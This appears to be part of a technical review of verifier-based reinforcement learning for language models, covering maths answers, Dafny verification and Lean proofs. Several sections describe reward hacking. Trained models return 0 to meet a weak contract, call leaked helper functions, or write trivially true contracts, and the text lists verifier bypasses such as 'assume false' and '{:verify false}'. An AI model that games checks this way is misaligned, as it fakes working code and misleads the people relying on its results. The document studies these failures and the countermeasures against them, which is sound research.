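| Tasks | Method | Model calls | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Direct repair | 159 | 12 of 26 |
| Pilot | Direct repair with tools | 56 | 6 of 26 |
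| Pilot | Scaffold with proof reviser | 3,231 | 18 of 26 |
| VERINA | Direct repair | 945 | 117 of 187 |
| VERINA | Direct repair with tools | 435 | 109 of 187 |
| Dalek | Direct repair | 142 | 3 of 30 |
| Dalek | Direct repair with tools | 2,102 | 5 of 30 |

On the pilot set, the scaffold solved six more of the 26 tasks than direct repair, but it made 20 times as many model calls and cost $132.69 instead of $18.85. An earlier run had failed all 26 tasks, so some may have needed only another try. Tan's methods include a baseline that draws several independent solutions, but the thesis gives no results for it. The 23-point gain therefore doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

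An earlier version of the scaffold that split problems into parts without a strong repair loop solved 7 of the 26 tasks with 4,204 model calls. Another earlier version, which added repair guided by Lean's messages, solved 14 with 4,945 calls. Calls rose by less than a fifth while solved tasks doubled, so extra attempts are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. A version that split problems more deeply made 5,962 calls and solved only 11.

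Tan concludes from the pilot and VERINA results that simply giving a model tools can reduce its performance. But on both sets, direct repair with tools made far fewer model calls than the version without tools, and it may have produced fewer drafts. On Dalek, it made about 15 times as many calls as the version without tools and solved two more tasks.

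## Training on checked maths answers: how a verdict becomes a weight update

Unlike the repair loops described so far, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards changes the model's weights. Most research on it uses maths questions with known answers, because the checker then only has to extract the final answer from the model's solution and compare it with the answer key. The specification covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through bad reasoning also passes. These checkers sometimes give wrong verdicts on the final answer, but the derivation below assumes they don't.

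### From a success rate to a gradient

Suppose the model writes solution y to a question with probability P(y), and the reward r(y) is 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the sum of P(y) × r(y) over all solutions. Liu and colleagues give this average as the basic quantity to maximise in training. Because each reward is 0 or 1, the average equals the model's first-try success rate.

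To raise the average, the trainer needs its gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average rises fastest. Nobody can sum over all possible solutions. But the gradient of P(y) equals P(y) times the gradient of log P(y), which gives:

gradient of the average reward = average, over solutions the model writes, of r(y) × gradient of log P(y)

A trainer can estimate the right-hand side, called the *policy gradient*, by sampling a few solutions. The checker only has to supply a verdict on each one.

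So far, rejected solutions have no effect, because their reward is 0. The trainer can subtract the same constant from every reward without changing the gradient on average, because the probabilities add up to 1. A good constant is the model's usual success rate on the question, so that a pass counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. Some methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict that rate. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, needs no critic. It samples a group of K solutions to the same question and subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward to get that solution's *advantage*.

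Suppose the model writes eight solutions and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25, so each accepted solution has an advantage of +0.75 and each rejected one has −0.25. The update makes the accepted solutions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Since log P(y) is a sum with one term per token, the update weights every token in a solution by the same advantage.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified update that multiplies the probability of each option by e^(η × advantage), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. With η = 0.4, the model's share of correct solutions to the example question would rise from 25% to about 33%. Real training steps are far smaller.

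GRPO usually has three more parts. The first divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58. This gives extra weight to rare passes. A single pass among eight answers gets +2.65, while each of four passes among eight gets +1.00. Some later variants drop the division, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

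The second part is *clipping*. The trainer often makes several updates from one batch of solutions, and after the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote them. GRPO therefore divides each token's new probability by its old one. An accepted solution stops raising a token's probability once this ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2, and a rejected solution stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. The third part, which some versions omit, is a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

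### When the verdicts teach nothing

If all eight solutions fail, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. Every advantage is also 0 if all eight pass. For a question with success rate p, the probability that K independent solutions get mixed verdicts is 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

| Success rate p | Groups of eight with mixed verdicts | Information in one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.00 bits |
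| 0.2 | 83% | 0.72 bits |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.01 bits |

The last column is the entropy of the verdict, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable it is. At p = 0.01, a pass is very informative, at 6.6 bits, but 99 out of 100 verdicts are failures, which carry about 0.014 bits each. The figures are the same at p = 0.99, but a missing signal does little harm there because the model already solves these questions nearly every time.

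A model can score 50% on average and still learn nothing from any group, if it always solves half of its training questions and never solves the other half.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured how often every sampled solution to a question failed. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, this happened on 41.7% of the questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and on 79.2% of a harder set called DAPO-MATH. After one pass of GRPO training through the data, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%. When every solution fails, the drift penalty still applies, so the model still changes. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can make it unlearn things on hard questions.

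### One verdict for a whole solution

A solution can run to thousands of tokens, but the checker gives only one verdict on the whole solution. If the first nine steps are sound and the tenth is wrong, the update makes all ten less likely. If the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, the update makes the mistake more likely too. Working out which steps led to the verdict is the *credit assignment* problem.

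Training works anyway because the errors partly cancel. In the group with two passes and six failures, if both passes and two of the failures use a certain substitution, the substitution gets a net push of 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1.0. A phrase that appears in all eight solutions gets a net push of zero, but an irrelevant phrase that happens to appear in both passes and none of the failures gets +1.5. Over many groups such coincidences average out, and the substitution ends up with the larger total push.

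This takes many samples, and it doesn't remove habits that reliably appear alongside correct answers but don't help produce them. Agrawal and colleagues similarly argue that training on final answers can reinforce shortcuts that preserve accuracy without improving the reasoning.

### Partial credit, step scores and the choice of questions

One remedy is to give failed attempts different scores. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. Their first training run rewarded only complete success and never beat the starting model. They then rewarded the number of individual tests passed. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, or 13 more of its 89 tasks. The final recipe, which used a critic rather than groups, also included several measures to stabilise training, so the new reward may not account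 for the whole gain.

Partial credit changes what the model is trained to do, because the model can earn points by passing easy tests without finishing the task. The T1 team tried to prevent this by removing tasks whose tests were too weak.

Maths answers can get partial credit too. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on randomly generated arithmetic, where a typical answer is 8586.00036544592. The models almost never matched such an answer exactly, so the researchers started the reward at 1 and subtracted up to 0.5 each for absolute and relative error. Here, an answer of 8500 earns about 0.50 and an answer of 4000 earns about 0.23. Training can then favour the closer attempts even when a group contains no correct answers.

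VeriGate scores the steps instead. If a group has mixed verdicts, it works like ordinary GRPO. If every solution fails, a second trained model scores each reasoning step, and the push on a token depends on the scores of its own step and all later ones. Averaged over six benchmarks, this raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 24.8% with GRPO to 27.8%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 42.0% to 43.6%. (The "20% and 12%" in the abstract are averages of relative gains.)

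About 70% of the smaller model's improvement came from a single benchmark, and a simpler variant of GRPO reached 26.6% without any step scores. The step scorer can also be wrong. When Agrawal and colleagues used its scores as the only reward, the smaller model reached 31.2% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 71.1% under ordinary GRPO.

The trainer can also choose questions of suitable difficulty. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose verdicts are all the same, but the model still has to write the solutions in them. At p = 0.01, the model must write about 13 groups of eight on average, or roughly 100 solutions, to get one group with mixed verdicts. Larger groups also help, since 47% of groups of 64 solutions have mixed verdicts at p = 0.01.

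*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for some outside structure, such as a graded sequence of questions. The questions that most need new reasoning give no signal, so a trainer who just repeats them may wait a very long time for one.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

If the verdicts drive the improvement, replacing them with noise should stop it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained with each of five rewards.

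| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model favoured | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each solution had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. This result did not hold for most other models. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. There, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

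Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. With correct rewards, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it also learned something besides writing code from the correct verdicts.

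A prompt can produce much of the same effect. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. But it also reports that training on that single example gave some improvement beyond what the prompt or a format reward could.

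Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed several papers of this kind, argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model with a better prompt before anyone claims its reasoning has improved. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain disappears in this comparison. The official chat template had lowered the model's initial score, and training mostly raised the score back to its level without the template.

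### Why a coin toss can raise a score

Random rewards shouldn't favour correct solutions. If most of the rewarded solutions are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and the advantages average to zero. Researchers have offered three explanations for the gains.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping explains the effect of random rewards. Under these rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel as long as the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.02. It can still reach the lower limit, so clipping raises its probability on balance. Behaviours that are already common therefore become more common, including, for this model, writing code.

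The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the 2026 conference version gives clipping as the explanation.

Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Random rewards might therefore bring out answers that the model had memorised.

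On the freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach a model arithmetic. But the correct reward in that test gave partial credit while the random one was all or nothing, so they differed in more than accuracy. Long sums also give a model fewer chances to switch to a better method than varied competition problems do. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which memorised answers alone can't explain.

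Chen and colleagues reject both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often helped more with clipping turned off. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, did not reproduce the gain without clipping, though they also report that such runs vary a lot by chance. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more from random rewards, whatever their family, citing gains for a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. But they also report that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so it is a weak counterexample.

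Their mathematical model also does not explain the gain. The expected loss from a random reward equals the whole ideal push towards correct solutions, so those solutions get no net push on average, however strong the language model is. The calculation may still explain why strong models have steadier training curves.

Other work supports parts of each account. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers in the models through which random rewards switch them from reasoning to memorised answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model that almost never wrote code, but only on two types of task. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so this uncertainty affects much of the field.

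To measure what a checker's verdicts contributed to training, researchers can compare the run with one that uses random rewards, just as they can compare a feedback loop with resampling. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained on the checker's verdicts and 21.4 when trained on random rewards, a difference of 7.7 points. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a standard control.

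### New abilities or likelier answers

Even with correct rewards and fresh questions, training might only make a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued this in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compared trained models with their starting models over many attempts per problem. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the comparison showed that training often raised the first-try success rate but did not raise the rate of solving a problem within a large number of attempts, and sometimes lowered it.

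Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and practically never solves the second. Its average first-try success rate rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

GRPO can plausibly produce this outcome. At a 2% pass rate, only 15% of groups of eight contain a pass, so the second problem rarely gives a signal. The first problem produces many updates, which make the model more likely to use whatever method works there. Because both problems share the same weights, the model also becomes more likely to use that method on the second. *AGPO* (2026), which describes a modified training method, also starts from the view that training amplifies correct solutions the starting model already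 had, but loses some of them.

However, success within many attempts is a flawed measure of ability. The checker checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in the AIME competition, a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of getting any given problem right within 256 attempts. Lucky guesses inflate the score of a starting model with varied answers more than that of a trained model that keeps giving the same answer.

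*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) replies to Yue and colleagues by tracking individual problems instead of the total solved. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, both in a maths validation set and in a separate benchmark. Meanwhile, other problems became unsolvable, and as training continued these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total can therefore stay flat or fall even as the model becomes able to solve new problems. With updates restricted to the hardest training problems, success within 256 attempts rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

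A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its success rate is one in a thousand, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and a second 256 attempts, with no training in between, would solve about a quarter of such problems. This may explain some of the newly solvable problems, but it can't explain why the overall rate rose in the restricted training.

Wu and colleagues also found some evidence that training can expand what a model is able to solve. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on the random arithmetic than the best of 16 attempts by its starting model, but Llama 3.1 8B did not. Beating the best of 16 attempts is easier than beating the best of 256, but contamination can't explain the Qwen result.

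Other recent work supports the view of Yue and colleagues. Luv Verma sums it up in the chapter title "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand" in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a book based on training runs on one or a few graphics cards. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors internally. It concludes that training changes the final distribution of outputs but leaves those representations largely unchanged.

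The two sides now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ordinary training on final answers mostly makes the model more likely to produce correct solutions it could already produce. The model also becomes able to solve some new problems and loses the ability to solve others, and the choice of training problems affects the balance. Whether the new solutions count as new abilities depends partly on definition, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. For practical purposes, a model that goes from solving a problem once in 100,000 attempts to once in three has gained a new ability.

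Either way, training has changed the generator so that its first answer is correct more often. This helps most when someone uses only the first answer. Someone who has a sound checker and can run many attempts may prefer the starting model, which would solve both problems in the two-problem example within 256 attempts.

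## Training on Dafny verification: proofs of weak specifications and rare repairs

Dafny checks a program more strictly than an answer key checks a maths solution, because it has to prove that the program meets its specification for every permitted input. Tan trained language models on Dafny's verdicts, and the reward rose quickly. But some accepted programs met the formal specification without solving the problem, and others called a solution that the prompt already contained.

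### Contracts and the staged reward

A Dafny method comes with a *contract*. Its `requires` lines (preconditions) state what must be true of the inputs, and its `ensures` lines (postconditions) state what the method guarantees about the result. Tan took tasks from APPS that other researchers had translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for testing. Each prompt contained an English description, a contract, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to write the body and any invariants the solver needed.

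The easiest way to pass a verifier is to change what it checks. A model could replace the postcondition with `ensures true`, add a precondition that rules out every difficult input, or turn verification off with `{:verify false}`. It could also write `assume false`, after which Dafny can prove anything, because anything follows from a contradiction. Tan's reward function compared the finished program's contract with the original and searched for such bypasses. A program that failed these checks or didn't compile earned 0. Otherwise it earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it didn't.

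The model wrote eight programs per task. When none of them verifies, the 0.1 given for compiling keeps training going, because programs that compile still score higher than those that don't.

This partial credit can have a large effect because the update divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program in a group of eight compiles and none verifies, the program that compiles gets an advantage of +2.65. A verified program would get the same advantage if the other seven didn't compile. If one program verifies, another only compiles, and the other six don't compile, the advantage of the one that only compiles is −0.11. The push towards code that merely compiles is therefore strongest on tasks where the model can't yet write a proof.

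### What a reward of 0.581 means

The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 over the first 430 training steps. By the end of the run, 70 steps later, it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training tasks had risen to 0.752, which suggests overfitting.

A reward of 0.581 means that between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs verified. The thesis's abstract gives the reward as a percentage, but this isn't the percentage of tasks solved, because programs that compiled without verifying earned a reward of 0.1. If none of the unverified programs compiled, 58.1% of the programs verified. If all of them compiled, the verified share v satisfies v + 0.1 × (1 − v) = 0.581, which gives 53.4%.

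The ambiguity matters more when the reward is low. Tan reports a final reward of 0.097 for a later run and describes it in the abstract as a verified pass rate of 9.7%. The same reward could come from a model whose programs compile 97% of the time and never verify.

A more basic reason not to call it a rate of solved tasks is that a verified program may not do what the task describes.

### Returning zero and calling the answer

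Tan logged the model's programs for five test tasks at regular checkpoints. The programs soon became short and changed little between checkpoints.

One of the tasks was a packing problem called Cowbell Packing. Its contract required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's entire method body was `result := 0`. Dafny correctly accepted this program because it meets the contract, but the program does not solve the packing problem.

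Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. This is a shortened version, with the model's solution in the last braces:

```
function AreaLeft(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

method Solve(a: int, b: int) returns (area: int)
  ensures area == AreaLeft(a, b)
{
  area := AreaLeft(a, b);
}
```

Unlike the cowbell program, the farm program gives correct answers. A human programmer might well write the same line, since the formula is the whole solution. But rewarding the model for calling a function that the prompt already defines teaches it very little about writing algorithms or proofs.

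One remedy is to declare the helper function *ghost*, so that the contract can refer to it but the compiled program can't call it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the source of Tan's tasks, used ghost functions to reduce such leaks. The remedy is only partial, because a model can still copy the formula into the method body.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from programs like these.

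### The given and the intended specification

Tan distinguishes the *given* specification, the contract that Dafny checks, from the *intended* specification, which is what the task is meant to require. Dafny's acceptance guarantees the intended behaviour only if the given specification implies the intended one. For Cowbell Packing it doesn't, and any program that always returns a non-negative number passes.

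The safeguards don't catch this, because they compare the finished contract with the original and the model left the contract unchanged. Tan defines a *strict success* as a verified program that keeps the contract and uses no bypass, and the *hack rate* as the share of verified programs that are not strict successes. By these definitions, returning 0 in Cowbell Packing is a strict success. A model that has learned mostly to exploit weak contracts can therefore have a low hack rate.

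Bursuc and colleagues had off-the-shelf models solve the tasks in their collection, then inspected five random successes for each language and source. About 9% of the inspected specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. They note that these are still valid tasks, though not the intended ones.

Weak contracts may be a worse problem in training than in a benchmark. A weak contract makes a task easy, so a small model is more likely to pass it occasionally, and GRPO learns only from tasks where some attempts pass and others fail. Early in training, tasks with weak contracts may supply much of the training signal.

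### Filtered tasks and a sparser reward

Tan then removed the bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every Dafny task in the collection from 0 to 3 for how faithful its contract was to the English description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult it was. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and allowed slight leakage. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS.

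On the filtered tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. Its reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline.

Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful but also sparser, and the argument is sound. Once the tasks that a model can pass by returning 0 are gone, a pass is better evidence of a correct solution. But passes are also rarer, so in more groups every attempt gets the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The training set was also small, with 919 tasks compared with 17,000 maths problems in the DAPO paper.

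The run itself is weaker evidence for the trade-off, because the tasks came from eight sources instead of one and the model now had to return its code in JSON, a structured text format. When Tan later trained a larger model on these tasks, about 70% of its early test answers were not valid JSON. Formatting errors could therefore explain much of the drop in the starting reward from 0.022 to 0.003.

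Sparse rewards also explain slow learning better than they explain forgetting. This model reached 0.247, then lost more than half of that within 30 steps. That looks more like unstable training, and Tan's runs had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

### Four attempts with Dafny's messages

Tan then trained a larger model, a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, to use the verifier's feedback. The model had up to four attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the next prompt contained the task, the latest program and Dafny's messages. A program that verified on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each extra attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so a success on the fourth earned 0.42. Changing the contract or bypassing verification now carried a penalty of 0.5. Because the training covered whole sequences of attempts, it could in principle improve both first drafts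 and repairs.

The share of test tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to a peak of 32.5% and ended at 31.1%. Despite this gain, the model does not seem to have learned to repair its programs, judging from Tan's logs of individual runs.

| Outcome | Training runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Verified on the first attempt | 242 | 87 |
| Verified after a failed attempt | 14 | 3 |
| Never verified | 544 | 230 |
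| Total logged | 800 | 320 |

Of the 90 successful test runs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. The model repaired only 3 of the 233 runs that failed at first, or 1.3%. The average number of attempts on the full test set also suggests that repairs were rare. At the end of training, the average was 3.14 and 31.1% of tasks were verified, which implies that the first attempt succeeded on roughly 24–29% of tasks.

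The three extra attempts therefore added little. Four fresh drafts might have done better, although the tasks the first draft failed would tend to be the harder ones. Tan did not make this comparison.

In 293 of the 558 training runs that failed at first (52.5%), the model's later edits became empty or nearly empty. In one task, the model had to write a method that finds the common type of several arrays. It first wrote a real loop, but Dafny could not prove that the loop's invariant held at the start. The model then submitted an empty method body, which compiled but didn't verify, followed by two attempts that didn't compile.

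The reward may have encouraged this behaviour, because an empty body that compiles earns 0.1, the same as a program whose proof lacks only one invariant. Tan suggests training on failed programs paired with their repairs, since a reward for verification alone is too coarse to teach a targeted fix.

One of the few successful repairs was to a program that finds the largest number in an array. The first invariant was too weak to prove the postcondition. On the fourth attempt, the model got the program to verify by splitting the invariant into two facts: the current maximum appears in the part of the array already scanned, and nothing in that part is larger.

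The first drafts did get better. Even if every success before training had come on the first attempt, the first-try success rate would have been only 5.4%, far below the rate at the end. Some of this gain had nothing to do with proofs, because invalid JSON fell from about 70% of test answers to 1–2%. But the share of answers that compiled also rose, from about 5% to 67%, and the share that verified rose from 1–2% to about 10%. (The last figure is so much lower than 31.1% because it counts every attempt, including the failed repairs.)

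### Comparing the three runs

The abstract presents 31.1% as an improvement on the filtered run's 9.7%. The table's ranges for the two single-attempt runs are the verified shares consistent with the reported rewards, assuming both runs used the same staged reward. All figures are percentages of test tasks.

| Run | Before training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS tasks, one attempt | 0–2.2 | 53.4–58.1 | 48.8–53.9 |
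| Filtered tasks, one attempt | 0–0.3 | 16.3–24.7 | 0–9.7 |
| Filtered tasks, up to four attempts | 5.4 | 32.5 | 31.1 |

The two runs on filtered tasks differ in model size, training software, reward and number of attempts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the feedback, as Tan acknowledges. The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% is better evidence that training worked, because the model, the test tasks and the number of attempts stayed the same. But it comes from a single run, and it doesn't show that Dafny's messages were necessary, since training the larger model on single attempts might have improved its first drafts just as much.

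### When the model writes the contract

In Tan's tasks, the contracts were weak before the model saw them. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reversed the task by giving the model finished Dafny code and requiring it to write the contract and the invariants. The model could therefore earn an easy reward by writing a weak contract.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. When the reward depended only on whether the code compiled and verified, the models left out conditions that were hard to prove and added ones that were always true. One contract guaranteed that 500 is at most 5,000, and another contained a condition ending in "or true".

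The researchers therefore added a *subset reward*, which a contract earns if it is at least as strong as a reference contract. Dafny itself checks two implications:

1. Whenever the reference's precondition holds, the new precondition holds too, so the new contract covers at least the same inputs.
2. For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference's postcondition, so the new contract promises at least as much.

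In one example, a loop subtracts 1 from k exactly n times. The reference contract requires n > 0 and k > n, and guarantees that the result is at least 0. A generated contract requires only that n and k are not negative, and guarantees that the result equals k − n. It earns the reward because it covers more inputs and its guarantee is more precise.

The table gives results for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, on 512 test programs. The figures are percentages of single outputs written without feedback.

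| Training | Contract verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.9 | 34.2 |
| Then rewards for compiling and verifying | 92.6 | 37.3 |
| Then the subset reward as well | 85.9 | 55.3 |

Rewarding verification alone raised the verified share by almost 30 percentage points but raised the share of strong contracts by only 3 points. Among the verified contracts, the proportion as strong as the reference fell from 54% to 40%. With the subset reward, that proportion rose to 64%.

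A stricter reward lowered the headline score, as in Tan's filtered run. But training didn't stall, probably because the fine-tuned model already met the strict condition 34% of the time, whereas Tan's model started the filtered run with a reward of 0.003. This suggests that a faithful reward can work if the model first learns enough from examples to earn it fairly often.

The improvement also partly carried over to harder programs that combine several functions. The 14-billion-parameter model's verified share on these programs was 14.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 8.3% after fine-tuning alone.

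The subset reward depends on the reference contracts, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, and these can be weak too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, avoid comparing contracts directly with a reference. They run the program, change its output to produce wrong results, and reward a verified contract according to the share of these wrong results it rejects.

A contract for a program that finds the largest element of an array might require only that the result be at least as large as every element. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it would allow the answer 100. In the paper's example, this contract rejects one of four false results. Adding the condition that the result must be an element of the array raises the number rejected to three.

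Huang and colleagues note that their measure compares the contract with the code, not with what the code was meant to do. If the code contains a bug, the best-scoring contract will accurately describe the buggy behavior.

### Rewarding parts of a proof

Tan's staged reward gives partial credit for compiling, which has little to do with how close a program is to being proved correct. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward the parts of the proof that succeed. They sort the conditions Dafny must prove into categories, such as postconditions and termination. If a task has N_c conditions in category c and the program fails e_c of them, the category's score is r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c. The partial credit is the weighted average of these scores.

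When the model writes both the code and the proof, postconditions have weight 1 and termination has weight 0.25. Suppose a task has two postconditions and one termination condition, and the program fails only one postcondition. The program gets a credit of (1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.25 = 0.6, while one that doesn't compile gets 0. The researchers fix N_c, the number of conditions of each type, before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding easy conditions.

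A fully verified program gets a 2-point bonus. One that verifies only after the model changes the contract gets no bonus and loses 1 point, so it scores below any legitimate partial proof. An unproved assumption subtracts 3 points.

Ma and colleagues compared this partial-credit reward with a pass-or-fail reward under nearly identical conditions, using a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. When the model had to write both the code and the proof for Dafny programs, the untrained model verified 66.1% of the test tasks. Training with the pass-or-fail reward raised this to 71.0%, and training with partial credit raised it to 93.5%. When the model was given the code and only had to add the annotations, the two rewards gave similar results, 75.2% and 76.7%.

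These success rates are for a whole system, in which the model had up to 20 turns with the verifier and a second trained model could finish its proofs. Without that second model, the system trained with partial credit reached 88.7%. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test tasks, which inflates the results for all the trained systems.

The gap between 71.0% and 93.5% is still good evidence that rewards can become more frequent without going to programs with altered contracts. But the method assumes the given contract is correct, so a program that returned 0 for Cowbell Packing would get the full reward.

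## Theorem provers trained on proofs that Lean accepts

The strongest evidence that a formal checker can improve a generator comes from models that prove theorems in Lean. A Lean user states a theorem and builds the proof from commands called *tactics*, each of which changes the list of goals that remain. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. The theorem is the specification, so if it is stated correctly, a model can't pass Lean's check with a worthless answer the way Tan's model passed Dafny's by returning 0.

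### Expert iteration

The basic training method is *expert iteration*, a loop of four steps.

1. The model writes many candidate proofs for each statement in a collection.
2. Lean checks them, and the trainer discards the ones it rejects.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the model on the accepted proofs, which makes similar proofs more likely.
4. The new model tries again, including on harder statements that the old one could not prove.

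Unlike GRPO, this loop learns only from successes. A rejected proof has no effect on the weights.

Suppose the model proves a statement with probability p on each attempt. If p is above zero and the model gets enough attempts, the trainer gets at least one proof, and every proof it keeps is correct. A model that learned to reproduce those proofs perfectly would succeed every time, whether p had been 50% or 0.1%. If p is zero, the trainer has no proofs to keep, so the model learns nothing from that statement. As with GRPO, a very small p has nearly the same effect as zero.

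On the training statements, a round of expert iteration can at best teach the model to prove on its first attempt what it could already prove within many attempts. The model can progress further only if training on the statements it sometimes proves also raises its chance of proving some of the others above zero, so that the next round can use them.

### The generation-verification gap

Without an external checker, a model can run the same loop by judging its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model can gain this way. It defines the *generation-verification gap* as the accuracy of the answers the model keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the paper's example, three out of five answers to a word problem are correct. The model keeps three answers, two of them correct, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage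 points. A perfect checker would have kept only the three correct answers, for a gap of 40 points.

Song and colleagues found several cases where the gap was close to zero.

- *Small models.* On maths questions, models such as Qwen-2 0.5B gained nothing from nearly every method of judging, although they got some of the answers right.
- *Factual questions.* The gap was below one point for Qwen-2 models of all sizes. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either.
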